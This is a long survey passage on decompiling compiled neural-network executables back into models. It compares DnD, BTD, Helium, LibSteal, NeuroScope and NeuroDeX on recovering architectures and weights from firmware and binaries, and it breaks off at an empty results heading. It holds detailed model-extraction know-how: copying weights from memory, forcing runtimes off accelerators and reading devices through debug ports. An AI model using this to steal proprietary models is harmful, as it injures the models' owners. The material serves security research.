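Liu and colleagues argue that a C decompiler is not sufficient for DNN executables, because it produces statements and the analyst needs a model. NeuroDeX, which Li and colleagues built three years later, seems to challenge this argument because it starts with the output of Ghidra, an ordinary decompiler. It uses a short, simple prompt to have a language model identify which operator a function implements from Ghidra's C-like text, and the answers are mostly right.

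Liu and colleagues' claim still holds despite this objection, because the decompiled text supplies only part of the specification. NeuroDeX has to run the program to find the connections and copy the weights from memory. For max pooling, it records an operator's real input and output, then tries different window sizes until a simulated operator produces the same output. It uses taint analysis, not the decompiled text, to identify additions or multiplications merged into a convolution.

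Language models have made Ghidra's output much more useful for studying compiled networks, because they can recognise a softmax or a pooling operator in untidy code without a pattern for each compiler. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that ordinary decompiled code "does not offer much help to an analyst" studying a compiled network. That was reasonable when only people and pattern-matching programs read the code, but it no longer holds. A language model's help still depends on the text staying readable, and Li and colleagues accept that obfuscation could defeat this part of their tool.

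The disagreement is also partly about how the output will be used. A perfectly faithful C version of a DNN executable, with all its data, would contain everything needed to run the network. That might be enough for moving the program to another processor, but computing gradients, retraining a layer or compiling the network for a graphics processor would require reconstructing the operators from the C code.

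### Whether operators keep their meaning across compilers

Model decompilers work on more than one compiler because they assume, as Liu and colleagues state, that compilers preserve an operator's mathematical meaning even though they produce very different code for it. Liu and colleagues illustrate the differences in code with the first convolution of VGG16, a large image classifier. Glow compiles it into code with many tangled jumps. TVM's version is simpler, and full optimisation simplifies it further. NNFusion produces little more than a call to a library function.

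Liu and colleagues used symbolic execution to extract formulas for a convolution from code compiled by Glow, by TVM with optimisation, and by TVM without it. All three formulas were sums of products of inputs and weights. Glow's also had a "max", which came from its optimisations, so they based their tool on the parts that all the versions shared.

The assumption has to be true of the network as a whole, since a compiler that changed what a network computes would be faulty. It is less certain that each operator keeps a separate meaning that a tool can find. Fusion makes this difficult, because when a compiler merges a convolution with a ReLU, the resulting function's formula covers both operators and the decompiler has to decide where to split it. Wu and colleagues use the fact that the second operator is usually an activation function such as ReLU, which they can recognise at the end of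 the formula. This works for the most common kind of fusion, but it would not recover a batch normalisation that the compiler had absorbed into the weights, because the formula then contains only an ordinary convolution.

A compiler can change where a formula's numbers are stored in memory without changing the formula. For example, it can interleave weights much as it interleaves channels, storing the first weight of four or eight filters side by side, followed by their second weights. If a decompiler reads the weights in the usual order, it recovers the correct values but puts them in the wrong places, and the recovered model fails.

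BTD, the decompiler built by Liu and colleagues, has patterns for recognising such layouts. They worked for 33 of the 34 TVM convolutions optimised this way. The remaining one, in the ResNet18 network, loaded its weights in an unexpected order, and BTD failed to recover about 73,000 of them and did not detect the error. To check the rest of the network, Liu and colleagues corrected this layer using the original model, which a real analyst would not have.

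BTD failed once even on unoptimised code. TVM had inserted an operator that rearranged the input before one of ResNet18's convolutions, so the addresses in the formula no longer reflected the shape of the filter. BTD got 4 of the network's 51 dimensions wrong, though in this case its error-correction rules repaired the result automatically.

A formula also does not always identify a single operator. A convolution and a fully connected layer are both sums of products, and Wu and colleagues tell them apart by the number of loop variables, which is two for the fully connected layer and at least four for the convolution. The code for adding a bias is also similar to the code for adding the outputs of two layers. They differ only in whether the second set of numbers is stored in the program or comes from another operator, and BTD sometimes mislabeled them. Some labeling errors are harmless. For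 example, a convolution with a 1 by 1 filter on a 1 by 1 image does exactly what a fully connected layer does, so either label gives a working model.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from Li and colleagues' criticism of BTD. BTD first names each operator with a classifier trained on the names of machine instructions, then extracts formulas. Li and colleagues found that many of the classifier's training examples also appeared in its test data. After they removed the duplicates and retrained it, its average accuracy was between 55% and 80%, depending on the compiler, version and optimisation level. Yet once they had corrected the operator names by hand, the rest of BTD recovered every attribute, and the rebuilt models gave the right outputs. The formulas were therefore reliable across the six networks and nine compiler configurations in the comparison, even though the instruction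 sequences were a poor guide to the operators.

### Helium, an intermediate case

Mendis and colleagues recovered mathematical operations from optimised x86 code seven years before the first DNN decompilers. Their tool, Helium, extracts stencils, which are computations that produce each output value from a fixed pattern of neighbouring input values. To speed up old software, Helium translates these stencils into Halide, a language for image processing, and Halide's compiler then optimises them for a modern processor.

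Ordinary image-processing code can closely resemble a convolution in a neural network. To compute each output pixel, a simplified version of Photoshop's blur filter doubles the corresponding input pixel, adds its left and right neighbours, adds 2 for rounding, and divides the total by 4. This amounts to a convolution with weights of 1, 2 and 1, but a programmer chose the weights, whereas a neural network learns them during training.

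Helium first has to find the filter's code within Photoshop. Finding the model is not a problem in a DNN executable that contains little else. The user runs Photoshop once with the filter and once without, and Helium compares the code that ran. For the blur, this cut 500,850 blocks of code to 3,850. Helium then checked which of those blocks read and wrote image data, which narrowed the search to 14 blocks containing 328 instructions.

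Helium then records these instructions as they run and works backwards from each output pixel to a formula, much as model decompilers do. At first the formulas refer to particular pixels. To generalise them, Helium assumes that an input's column is *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*y* + *a*₃, where *x* and *y* are the column and row of the output. In the blur example, outputs at (7, 9), (8, 9) and (9, 8) use inputs in columns 8, 9 and 10:

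```
7·a₁ + 9·a₂ + a₃ = 8
8·a₁ + 9·a₂ + a₃ = 9
9·a₁ + 8·a₂ + a₃ = 10
```

The solution is *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0 and *a*₃ = 1, so the input column is always *x* + 1. Similar equations give the rows and the positions of the neighbours.

Photoshop's control flow falls between that of ordinary software and that of a neural network. Most filters treat every pixel alike, but the threshold filter turns bright pixels white and the others black. Helium recovers a formula for each outcome and another for the condition that selects between them. This works only if the test image contains both kinds of pixel. For filters with complicated conditions, the user has to design an image that triggers every branch.

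Mendis and colleagues also avoided the vector instructions that make DNN executables hard to read. When Photoshop checked which instructions the processor supported, their software reported that it had no vector instructions, so Photoshop ran code that didn't use them. They did this to limit the number of instructions that Helium had to handle, and say the restriction is not fundamental. A model compiled ahead of time may contain no version without vector instructions, so its decompiler has to handle whatever instructions the compiler produced.

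Other limits of Helium matter less for networks. It could recover Photoshop's box blur for only one radius at a time, because the number of terms in the formula depends on the radius. In a DNN executable, the filter size is already fixed. Helium could also recover the step in which Photoshop's brightness filter applies a table to the image, but not the table itself, which the filter calculates from the user's setting. A network's weights are constants stored in the program, so a decompiler can copy them without knowing how training produced them.

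Helium fully recovered seven Photoshop filters. Mendis and colleagues tested them on 100-megapixel photographs, and six gave results bit-for-bit identical to Photoshop's. The seventh, the box blur, used floating-point arithmetic and differed slightly in some pixels because Helium had reordered the additions. It also ran more slowly than the original. Adobe's programmers had saved work by updating a running total as the blur moved across the image. Helium's simplified formula was correct and easier to read, but it lost this optimisation, and Halide's compiler did not restore it.

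Mendis and colleagues acknowledge that Helium's method is not sound, meaning it doesn't guarantee a correct translation, and they recommend testing its results like any other software. *Verified Lifting of Stencil Computations* (Kamil, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) presents a sound method for a related task. The method generates a mathematical summary of a stencil, searches for a counterexample and uses any it finds to improve the next summary, until it can prove one correct. But it starts from Fortran source code, where the loops and arrays are still visible. BTD, DnD and NeuroDeX start from machine code, as Helium did, and their evaluations also rely on comparing outputs for a sample of inputs.

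## Decompilers that analyse the machine code

Between 2022 and 2024, five research groups published tools that recover models, or parts of them, from compiled code. The most important are DnD (Wu and colleagues, 2022) and BTD, short for "Bin to DNN" (Liu and colleagues, 2023). The two groups worked in parallel. Liu's group first submitted its paper in October 2021 and noticed DnD only while preparing the final version. DnD analyses a program without running it, whereas BTD also records the program as it runs.

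Both papers explain their method on a convolution of the same size as the small example in the previous section: a 2 by 2 filter on one channel of 3 by 3 numbers, which gives a 2 by 2 output. In C-like code it looks like this:

```
for (i = 0; i < 2; i++)
  for (j = 0; j < 2; j++)
    for (u = 0; u < 2; u++)
      for (v = 0; v < 2; v++)
        out[i][j] += in[i+u][j+v] * w[u][v];
```

Here `i` and `j` give the position in the output, and `u` and `v` give the position in the filter. The compiled program has the same loops, but no names and no label showing that `w` holds weights.

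### How DnD turns loops into formulas

DnD first finds the operators. It uses angr, an open-source program analysis toolkit, to map the jumps in the code and find the loops. It then collects every function that contains nested loops or calls a mathematical routine such as the exponential. One function should call more of these candidates than any other, because it runs the whole network from input to output. DnD drops any candidate that this function doesn't call. For example, a routine that unpacks photographs might also have nested loops, but the network's main function shouldn't need to call it.

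Next, DnD works out the loop variables and how far each one counts. It looks for a register that the program sets to a constant when a loop begins, increases by a constant on every pass, and checks when deciding whether to leave the loop. To find such registers, DnD puts a symbol in every register that the program sets to a constant at the start of a loop, then executes the function symbolically. Wherever the code could repeat a loop or leave it, DnD follows only the path that leaves, which prevents path explosion. In the example, the register for `u` starts at 0 and increases by 1 on each pass, and the loop ends when it reaches 2. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then works out that the loop runs twice.

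DnD executes the function again, this time with symbols for all four loop variables. When the code reads a number from memory, DnD keeps the formula for the address instead of fetching the number. Each row of the input holds three 4-byte numbers, so the address of `in[i+u][j+v]` is:

```
start of input + 12·(i + u) + 4·(j + v)
```

By the time the code writes its output, DnD has the whole calculation in symbols. It stores a summary that amounts to this:

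```
writes to:  out[i][j]
computes:   sum over u and v of  in[i+u][j+v] × w[u][v]
loops:      i, j, u, v  (each starts at 0, steps by 1, runs twice)
```

The sum runs over `u` and `v` because these variables appear in the calculation but not in the address of the output. DnD writes its summaries in an intermediate representation with two kinds of function. Reducing functions, such as a sum or a maximum, turn any number of values into one. Transforming functions, such as multiplication or a square root, take a fixed number of values. The representation has no registers or vector instructions, so a convolution compiled for an Arm chip and one compiled for a PC can have the same summary.

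Compilers often unroll short loops, writing out each pass as separate code to avoid testing whether the loop has finished. If a compiler unrolled the loop over `v`, the program would contain one statement with `w[u][0]` and another with `w[u][1]`. DnD detects that the two statements differ only by a regular step and replaces them with one statement that uses a new loop variable. If the code also applies a ReLU to each total, DnD splits the summary into a convolution and a ReLU, using the rule of thumb from the previous section.

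### How DnD rebuilds the model

DnD identifies an operator by comparing its summary with a library of templates. To make each template, Wu and colleagues wrote a small ONNX example of the operator by hand, compiled it with Glow and used the same analysis to summarise the result.

DnD compares formulas as trees. In the example, the tree has a sum at the top, a multiplication below it and two memory reads below that. DnD checks that both trees have the same shape and the same functions. It tries different orders, since *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, and uses angr's simplifier to recognise equivalent steps, such as doubling a number and shifting its binary digits one place to the left. All the templates came from Glow, yet they also matched the operators in programs compiled by TVM. This is good evidence that an operator's formula stays recognisable when the compiler changes, at least for the common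 operators in the test models.

DnD uses memory addresses to find the connections between operators. It puts the lowest and highest values of `i` and `j` into the address of `out[i][j]` to find the block of memory that an operator fills. A later operator that reads from this block takes the first operator's output as its input. If an operator reads a block that no earlier operator fills, DnD treats the contents as weights.

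The attributes come partly from the loops. Only `u` and `v` appear in `w[u][v]`, and each takes two values, so the filter is 2 by 2. For the padding, DnD records the code's checks for the border of zeros during symbolic execution. The example has none, so its padding is zero. For the stride, Wu and colleagues give this formula:

```
stride = (input width − filter width + 2 × padding + 1) / output width
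```

The formula gives the right answer for the example, (3 − 2 + 0 + 1)/2 = 1, but it is only approximate. A filter 3 wide that moves in steps of 2 across an input 5 wide fits in two positions, so the output is 2 wide, but the formula gives 1.5. The widths also don't always determine the stride. On an input 11 wide, the same filter produces an output 3 wide with a stride of either 3 or 4. The address formula would show which stride was used, because with a stride of 4 the code reads `in[4*i+u]`.

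Finally, DnD substitutes every combination of values of `u` and `v` into the formula for the address of `w[u][v]`, copies the number stored at each address and writes the model as an ONNX file. If it fails to match an operator, it skips that operator and reports where the missing function is.

### DnD's tests

Wu and colleagues tested DnD on three image classifiers. The smallest, which recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, has 12 operators and about 6,000 weights. The small ResNet described earlier has 25 operators and 80,000 weights. MobileNets v2, a network designed for phones, has 105 operators and 3.4 million weights.

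They compiled each model with Glow for three instruction sets: x86-64, which most PCs use; AArch64, the 64-bit Arm set; and Thumb, a compact Arm set common in microcontrollers. They used TVM only for x86-64 and Thumb because, as far as they knew, its ahead-of-time mode did not support AArch64. For all 15 resulting programs, the recovered operators and connections matched the original model's, as did the labels on all 10,000 inputs.

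Wu and colleagues also tried DnD on an NXP circuit board with an Arm Cortex-M7 processor. They used NXP's own development kit to build an image classifier from the small ResNet, installed it on the board and copied the program out through the debugging port. The model that DnD recovered agreed with the board on all 1,000 test images. This shows that the method works on a manufacturer's customised version of Glow, but they had built the application themselves and had open access to the board. The debugging port on a commercial product might be locked. They have since published DnD's code with two sample programs for this board and the models recovered from them.

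To estimate how widely DnD would work, Wu and colleagues collected 37 popular models, which used 70 different operators. They counted 59 that DnD could make templates for, including every operator in 30 of the models, though the appendix marks only 57 as supported. The missing operators include sorting, searching and recurrent operators, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which feeds its results back into itself at each step of a sequence. Having all the templates for a model is a much weaker result than decompiling it, which they did for only three of the 37.

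Other researchers have criticised DnD mainly for how it handles compiler optimisation. Liu and colleagues write that it does not explore the effects of optimisation deeply. Li and colleagues say that it does not handle optimisation effectively and that the computation required for symbolic execution limits the size of model it can support. The criticism is somewhat too broad, since DnD correctly separated fused convolutions and ReLUs in its tests. But those tests covered only three networks, none with more than 3.4 million weights, which is too few to establish how it would perform on large, heavily optimised programs.

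### How BTD names and connects operators

BTD identifies the operators before it has any formulas. IDA Pro divides the program into functions, and a neural network classifies each function from its opcodes, the names of its instructions. Different opcodes can mean nearly the same thing, as with `mulps` and `vmulps`, which both multiply several pairs of floating-point numbers at once. BTD therefore breaks opcodes into fragments. It starts with single letters and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair, until frequent runs such as `mulps` become single units. Both instructions then contain the same fragment, so the classifier can apply what it learned from one to the other.

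The classifier reads the fragments in order and outputs yes or no for each of 14 possible operators for Glow, or 30 for TVM. More than one yes indicates a fused function. If there are none, the function is probably a helper that the compiler added, for instance to manage memory. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on 15 image classifiers that were not among their test models, and took the labels from information that the compilers can print. It labelled every function in the Glow programs correctly. On ResNet18 compiled by TVM with full optimisation, its accuracy was between 98.15% and 99.69%, depending on the version. These figures are probably too high, because Li and colleagues later found overlap between the training and test data.

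Because a ReLU follows most convolutions in the training data, the classifier sometimes reported a ReLU after a fused convolution and addition that had none. BTD corrects this mistake later, when it has the formula, because the formula for a ReLU must contain a "max". Similar rules correct the labels of additions and of operators that split or join tensors. With these automatic corrections, all the labels in the test programs were right.

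An extended version of the classifier identifies the compiler and whether it optimised the code, and it made no errors in the tests. BTD needs this information because compilers pass arguments in different orders. A convolution function from TVM receives the addresses of the input, the weights and the output, in that order, while one from Glow receives those of the output, the input, the weights and the biases.

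BTD finds the connections by running the program on any input of the right format. It uses Intel Pin, a tool that inserts extra code into a running program, to record the addresses that each function receives, then matches output addresses to input addresses. This takes a few seconds. The recovered connections matched the original models exactly for unoptimised TVM programs. Optimisation changes the graph, so Liu and colleagues relied on the recompilation test for the other programs.

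### Shortening the record of a run

BTD then needs formulas for the convolutions and other operators that have dimensions, which in the paper's usage include the filter size and stride. BTD uses Pin to record one pass through an operator's outermost loop, then shortens the recording with taint analysis.

Liu and colleagues report that taint analysis cut the recording of an ordinary Glow convolution from an average of 12.5 million instructions to about 104,000, and that of an unoptimised TVM convolution from about 369,000 to 42,000. BTD uses taint analysis only for convolutions and fully connected layers, because the recordings of other operators are generally short enough to process whole. Symbolic execution of the remaining instructions usually takes a few minutes.

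DnD's formula contains loop variables and describes all the outputs of an operator at once, whereas BTD's describes a single output with the actual addresses from the recording. BTD therefore has to infer the loops from the spacing of those addresses.

### The dimensions of a convolution, worked through

For the small convolution, BTD obtains the formula below. The numbers in brackets are byte offsets from the first input and the first weight.

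```
out = in(0)·w(0) + in(4)·w(4) + in(12)·w(8) + in(16)·w(12)
```

DnD's address formula gives the same input offsets when `i` and `j` are 0. BTD also knows how much memory the operator uses, because it runs the program again and records every address that the operator reads or writes. Suppose that the weights and the output each occupy 16 bytes, and that the previous operator's output was a single number, 1 by 1. The dimensions then follow:

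| Dimension | Evidence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter width | Offsets 0 and 4 are neighbours, then comes a gap | 2 |
| Input channels | The formula reads four inputs | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 |
| Width of the padded input | The filter's second row starts at offset 12 | 12 / 4 = 3 |
| Padding | The previous output was 1 wide | (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 |
| Output channels | 16 bytes hold 4 weights | 4 / (1 × 2 × 2) = 1 |
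| Stride | 16 bytes hold a 2 by 2 output | 2 = ⌊(3 − 2) / S⌋ + 1, so S = 1 |

The padding calculation assumes that the program has copied its input into a larger block with zeros around the edge. The previous operator produced a block 1 wide and the convolution reads a block 3 wide, so the border adds one number on each side. Liu and colleagues print this calculation as (3 − 2)/2 = 1, which is evidently a slip, since (3 − 2)/2 is a half.

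Each output channel has its own filter, so the number of output channels is the total size of the weights divided by the size of one filter, which is 16 bytes here. If the weights had occupied 128 bytes, there would have been eight output channels.

The stride formula counts the positions where the filter fits, and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The width of 3 already includes the padding, so adding the padding again would give the wrong stride. BTD also assumes images and filters are square, because it calculates a tensor's height as the square root of the number of values in one channel.

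Other operators need simpler rules. In a fully connected layer, every output uses every input, so the number of multiplications in the formula equals the number of inputs. For pooling, BTD finds the stride by comparing the formulas for two neighbouring outputs. If the lowest input address in the second is 8 bytes higher than in the first, the window has moved by two 4-byte numbers, so the stride is 2.

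### Putting the weights back in order

With the dimensions known, BTD copies the weights from memory while the program runs. It may still have to rearrange them, because an optimising compiler often interleaves the weights of several filters. Liu and colleagues give the example of a convolution with 256 filters of 3 by 3 over 128 input channels. In the formula for one output, the weights have these positions, which make sense if they count weights instead of bytes:

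```
0, 1024, 2048, 32, 1056, 2080, 64, 1088, 2112, …
```

In the ordinary layout, the list would start 0, 1, 2. Here, the first three positions are one row of the filter, and the fourth begins the same row in the next input channel. Neighbouring channels are 32 places apart because the compiler has put the corresponding weights of 32 filters side by side. Neighbouring positions within the filter are 1,024 (32 × 32) places apart, so the compiler has also grouped the channels in blocks of 32. BTD can use these two spacings to calculate where every weight belongs.

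### BTD's results

Liu and colleagues compiled each of seven networks in nine ways, using three versions of Glow and three versions of TVM, with each TVM version run both with and without optimisation. They also compiled an eighth network with two versions of NNFusion, for a total of 65 executables. The seven main networks have 675 operators and about 178 million weights in total, with more than three-quarters of the weights in VGG16. Six of them classify images. The seventh, FastText, processes text and has only three operators.

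BTD produced a correct specification for 59 of the 65 executables without manual repair. Processing all 65 took 60 hours. Liu and colleagues report in a later summary that the reviewers who checked software submitted to the conference gave BTD their "Reproduced" badge, so the result has support beyond the paper itself.

All six failures occurred on versions of ResNet18 compiled by TVM. In the three unoptimised versions, TVM had rearranged the input before a convolution, as the previous section described. This changed the spacing of the addresses, which BTD interpreted as a 6 by 6 filter over 16 channels, and it calculated that there were 8.44 filters. BTD detected the error because one of its rules requires dimensions to be whole numbers. It then used the neighbouring operators to determine that the convolution had 64 input channels and 128 output channels. The formula contained 576 multiplications,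 and 576/64 = 9, so the filter had to be 3 by 3. After the repair, the recompiled model behaved exactly like the original. The paper's detailed results describe the repair as automatic, but its summary lists these three errors among those that experienced users can quickly fix.

The three optimised versions failed because of the unexpected weight order described in the previous section, which TVM's automatic search for fast schedules probably produced. The roughly 73,000 affected weights are less than 1% of the network, but they changed the model's outputs. BTD's six rules check operator names and dimensions, which were correct here, so they did not detect the problem. A layer with 128 filters of 3 by 3 over 64 channels has 73,728 weights, so both kinds of failure probably involve the same layer.

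BTD had the same successes and errors on all three versions of TVM. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that it would keep working as the compilers changed. They also found that only 121 of the 4,292 code changes made to TVM from April 2020 to April 2022 concerned generating code for ordinary processors, and only three of those exceeded 100 lines. Their forecast was reasonable for the near future, but the newest version they tested was a development copy of TVM 0.9, and TVM has since reached 0.25.

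### What BTD and DnD could not yet handle

BTD needs a hand-written pattern for each operator whose dimensions it must recover. Liu and colleagues counted 36 such operators in the ONNX standard and had patterns for 22. They estimated that writing a simple new pattern would take several hours and a complicated one, such as for a convolution, several days. Adding a new operator for DnD to identify takes less work, because its templates come from compiling an example, but DnD also relies on hand-written rules to recover attributes such as padding.

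Four of the operators that BTD lacked are versions of convolution and matrix multiplication for quantised models. Liu and colleagues considered these operators rare in common models, but Li and colleagues argue that ignoring quantised models limited the practical use of all the earlier decompilers. Their criticism is persuasive for small devices, where developers use quantisation to save memory and computation.

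DnD's notation could not express the structure of recurrent networks, but BTD handled two small recurrent models. It could do so because Glow breaks their operators down into fully connected layers and elementwise arithmetic, which BTD already recognised. The compilers were the greater obstacle, since only the newest of the three Glow versions compiled both models correctly, and no version of TVM or NNFusion compiled either.

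The choice between the tools would also have depended on the device. BTD works only on x86 programs and has to run them, whereas DnD also handles Arm code and needs only a copy of the program. DnD was therefore the practical option for firmware taken from a microcontroller. For a large, optimised program on a PC, the evidence for BTD was much stronger and included tests on VGG16, a network with 138 million weights.

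### NNReverse, LibSteal and the tool by Shi and colleagues

Some TVM models shipped as three files rather than a single program: a library of compiled operator functions, a text file that lists the connections between them, and a data file with the weights. An analyst who has all three only needs to work out what each function does.

*Learning to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically* (2022) presents NNReverse, which converts each function into a list of numbers that represents its behaviour, then identifies it by finding the most similar function in a database of known operators. NNReverse takes the connections and weights from the other two files.

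*LibSteal* (Zhang, Wang and Wu, 2023) assumes an attacker who has only the library. The tool recovers the network's architecture but not its weights. It reads each function's input and output dimensions from the checks that TVM places at the start, then compiles many candidate layers with the same dimensions and finds the one the function most resembles. In the paper's example, a function halves the height and width of a 32 by 32 input with 64 channels. Its similarity to a max pooling layer was 0.94, compared with 0.52 for average pooling and 0.27 for a convolution.

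LibSteal then joins layers whose dimensions fit together. This causes its main weakness, because the library contains each distinct function only once, however many times the network uses it. LibSteal assumes that each convolution or pooling function appears once in the network, so repeated blocks disappear from the recovered model. To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues trained the recovered architectures from scratch:

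| Network | Layers recovered | Original accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 10 of 11 | 99.17% | 99.04% |
| VGG16 | 38 of 60 | 93.16% | 90.59% |
| ResNet20 | 49 of 72 | 91.65% | 83.92% |
| MobileNet | 66 of 91 | 83.16% | 75.00% |

The one layer missing from the MNIST classifier was a dropout layer, which only affects training and leaves nothing in the library. VGG16 lost the largest share of its layers but much less accuracy than ResNet20 or MobileNet, so accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of how much of the architecture LibSteal found. The retraining used the original training settings, and an attacker would still need suitable data.

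Shi and colleagues published another decompiler in 2024. Li and colleagues report that it supports only x86, cannot recover models with high accuracy and does not adequately support fused operators, but they give no figures. They extended its method for reading tensor dimensions from TVM's code and used it in their own decompiler.

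## Decompilers that use runtime data and language models

DnD and BTD recognise operators from machine code, so both depend to some extent on how the compiler generates that code. Two tools from 2025 reduce this dependence. NeuroScope identifies an operator from its input and output values. NeuroDeX has a general-purpose language model read the code, and finds much of the remaining information by running the program.

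### Recognising an operator from its data

NeuroScope, by Wu and colleagues, several of whom had also built DnD, identifies operators from their inputs and outputs. A function that receives −1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and 2.0 and returns 0, 0.5, 0 and 2.0 is probably a ReLU, whichever compiler produced it. Most operators are harder to recognise. A convolution's output also depends on weights that the analyst hasn't seen, and the shape of the data is unknown too. Eight consecutive numbers in memory could be a 2 by 2 by 2 tensor or a 4 by 2 one. There are too many combinations to try them all, so NeuroScope uses neural networks to infer the operator.

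Wu and colleagues generated the training data themselves to avoid tying these networks to any one compiler. Their generator picks an operator, gives it a random input, weights and attributes within realistic limits (filter widths from 1 to 7, for example), and computes the output. They produced 100,000 input-output pairs for each of 12 operators and kept a tenth of the data for testing.

One network identifies the operator, and a separate network then predicts each of its attributes, such as the stride. Every network takes the operator's input and then its output as long sequences of numbers, along with a few summary statistics, including the mean, the range and the number of zeros. The number of zeros helps distinguish a plain convolution from one fused with a ReLU, which produces many more zeros. On the synthetic test data, adding the statistics raised the accuracy of identifying operators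 from 88.71% to 98.13%.

On a real device, NeuroScope first has to find the data. It uses angr to list functions with deeply nested loops and vector instructions, then sets breakpoints, which pause the program, to see which of them run. Next, it records the memory addresses each function reads and writes inside its loops, and groups neighbouring addresses into blocks. It treats the largest block written as the output and the largest block read as the input. If the two largest blocks it reads are the same size, it treats both as inputs, as in an addition.

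The rule for inputs seems unreliable when a layer has more weights than inputs. The last layer of ResNet-18, for example, reads 512 inputs and 512,000 weights, so its largest block contains weights. Wu and colleagues write that weights usually take up less memory than inputs and outputs, but they do not explain how the tool handles exceptions. The tool still named at least 96% of fully connected layers correctly on the test boards.

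### Interpreters and accelerators

NeuroScope can analyse interpreter-based programs. DnD and BTD cannot, because an interpreter's code is the same for every network. When an interpreter runs a network with 20 convolutions, it calls its convolution function 20 times, each time with a different input and output. NeuroScope records every call and connects two calls if one reads the memory block that the other wrote. This recovers the graph that the interpreter built from its data file, so the analyst doesn't have to work out the file's format.

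Accelerator chips are a bigger obstacle because the runtime library sends them a whole group of operators at once and gets back only the group's final result, so the numbers passed between those operators can't be observed. However, accelerators usually support only some types of operator, and the library needs ordinary processor code for the rest. Most libraries include such code for every operator, in case the device has no accelerator.

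NeuroScope relies on this fallback. Wu and colleagues made the accelerator unavailable by removing the library that communicates with it or editing a configuration file, and the runtime then ran the entire network on the main processor. This worked on both of their boards that had accelerators. It would not work on Nvidia's Jetson boards with TensorRT, which has no such fallback. Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring the traffic between the processor and the accelerator instead, but have not built this.

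### How accurately NeuroScope recovers an architecture

Wu and colleagues report recovering five models on three devices. They could check the results for four models on two of the devices, an NXP microcontroller board without an operating system and a Texas Instruments board with Linux and an accelerator. The researchers built the test programs themselves with the manufacturers' development kits. Two of the models, Char-RNN and LSTM-MNIST, are recurrent networks, which NXP's kit did not support.

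For each model, the table shows how often NeuroScope named an operator correctly from a single run. It also shows how often NeuroScope recovered the exact architecture in 100 attempts, each using a majority vote from ten runs.

| Model | NXP i.MX RT1050 | TI SK-TDA4VM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 98.6%; 100% | 97.4%; 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 98.6%; 92% | 99.0%; 99% |
| Char-RNN | Not supported | 98.85%; 100% |
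| LSTM-MNIST | Not supported | 96.26%; 100% |

Every failed attempt confused average pooling with max pooling. An analyst could probably correct this error by computing both operations on the recorded input and comparing the results with the recorded output. The connections between operators were right for all six combinations of model and board.

The fifth model was an image classifier that came with DeepViewRT, a closed-source development kit for a third board, NXP's i.MX 8M Plus. NeuroScope recovered 58 operators, which Wu and colleagues describe as pairs of convolutions and ReLUs followed by average pooling and a softmax. They conclude that the architecture is identical to MobileNet v2, although they had no original to compare it with.

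This identification is uncertain. MobileNet v2 had 105 operators in DnD's tests, including addition operators that the description of the recovered model does not mention. A plain sequence of convolutions and ReLUs is closer to the first version of MobileNet. Wu and colleagues found that attacks prepared on a copy of MobileNet v2 fooled the classifier more often than attacks prepared on ResNet-50, which indirectly supports the identification, but attacks prepared on a closely related network might also have done better. The case does show that NeuroScope can obtain a plausible architecture from a program whose compiler and file format are both secret.

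NeuroScope outputs an ONNX description of the operators, their attributes and their connections, but it does not recover the weights. To add them, Wu and colleagues propose that once an operator and its attributes are known, a tool could try each possible arrangement of the weights in memory by running the operator on the recorded input, and keep the arrangement that reproduces the recorded output.

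Li and colleagues criticise NeuroScope for supporting only 12 operators and for not handling compiler optimisation effectively. Wu and colleagues estimate that adding an operator would take one or two days. They argue that optimisation shouldn't matter in principle, because it doesn't change an operator's inputs and outputs. But they concede that it could make the operators and their data harder to find, and they did not test heavily optimised programs.

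### How NeuroDeX names operators

Li and colleagues' tool, NeuroDeX, recovers weights as well as architecture, but only from programs compiled ahead of time. It starts by passing the executable to Ghidra. If TVM compiled the program, NeuroDeX reads each tensor's shape and number type from the checks described earlier.

The shapes are sometimes enough to identify the operator. For example, a function that turns a tensor of shape 1 × 1000 × 1 × 1 into one of shape 1 × 1000 must be a flatten operator, which removes the extra dimensions. In other cases, they leave a short list of candidates. If a function has one input and an output of the same shape, the candidates include ReLU, softmax, square root and clip, which limits values to a given range. NeuroDeX puts the list and Ghidra's C-like text into a prompt, and the language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) picks an operator from the list.

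Glow's functions have no checks to read, so the language model has to choose from all the supported operators.

Optimised TVM programs often merge a convolution with several additions and multiplications into one function. NeuroDeX examines each extra argument that this function receives. If the argument is an earlier operator's output, the function is adding the results of two layers. Otherwise, the argument is a constant, such as a bias. NeuroDeX then finds the first instruction that reads the constant and follows the value until it reaches a multiplication or an addition. Finally, the language model checks the end of the function's text for an activation function.

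### Attributes and weights

NeuroDeX calculates a convolution's stride and padding from its shapes, using the standard formula:

```
output width = ⌊(input width + 2 × padding − filter width) / stride⌋ + 1
```

It tries small values of stride and padding first. Suppose the input is 224 wide, the filter 7 and the output 112. A stride of 1 would make the output at least 218 wide. With a stride of 2, padding of 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives widths of 109, 110, 111 and 112, so the search stops at a stride of 2 and padding of 3.

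The first solution can be wrong, because two strides can give the same output width, as in the DnD example. NeuroDeX still recovered every attribute correctly in the TVM programs on which Li and colleagues compared it with BTD.

For Glow programs, NeuroDeX has to work out the shapes from memory accesses. In the first convolution of the small ResNet described earlier, it would find that the function reads 16 biases and 432 weights, and that the decompiled code has two loops of length 3. The 16 biases mean 16 filters, and 432 / (16 × 3 × 3) = 3, so the input has three channels.

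NeuroDeX uses the simulation method described earlier for max pooling and to find the order in which a program joins several tensors. The language model extracts some attributes directly from the decompiled code, such as the limits of a clip operator or the window size of average pooling, but it occasionally gets the arithmetic wrong. In one program, the code multiplied by 0.00591716, which is 1/169, so the window was 13 by 13, but the model output 17.

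NeuroDeX recovers the weights by copying them from memory while the program runs and putting them in the standard order. BTD has to infer an optimised order from patterns in the addresses, but NeuroDeX can read it from TVM's checks. NeuroDeX then rebuilds the whole network in PyTorch.

### Results on ordinary models

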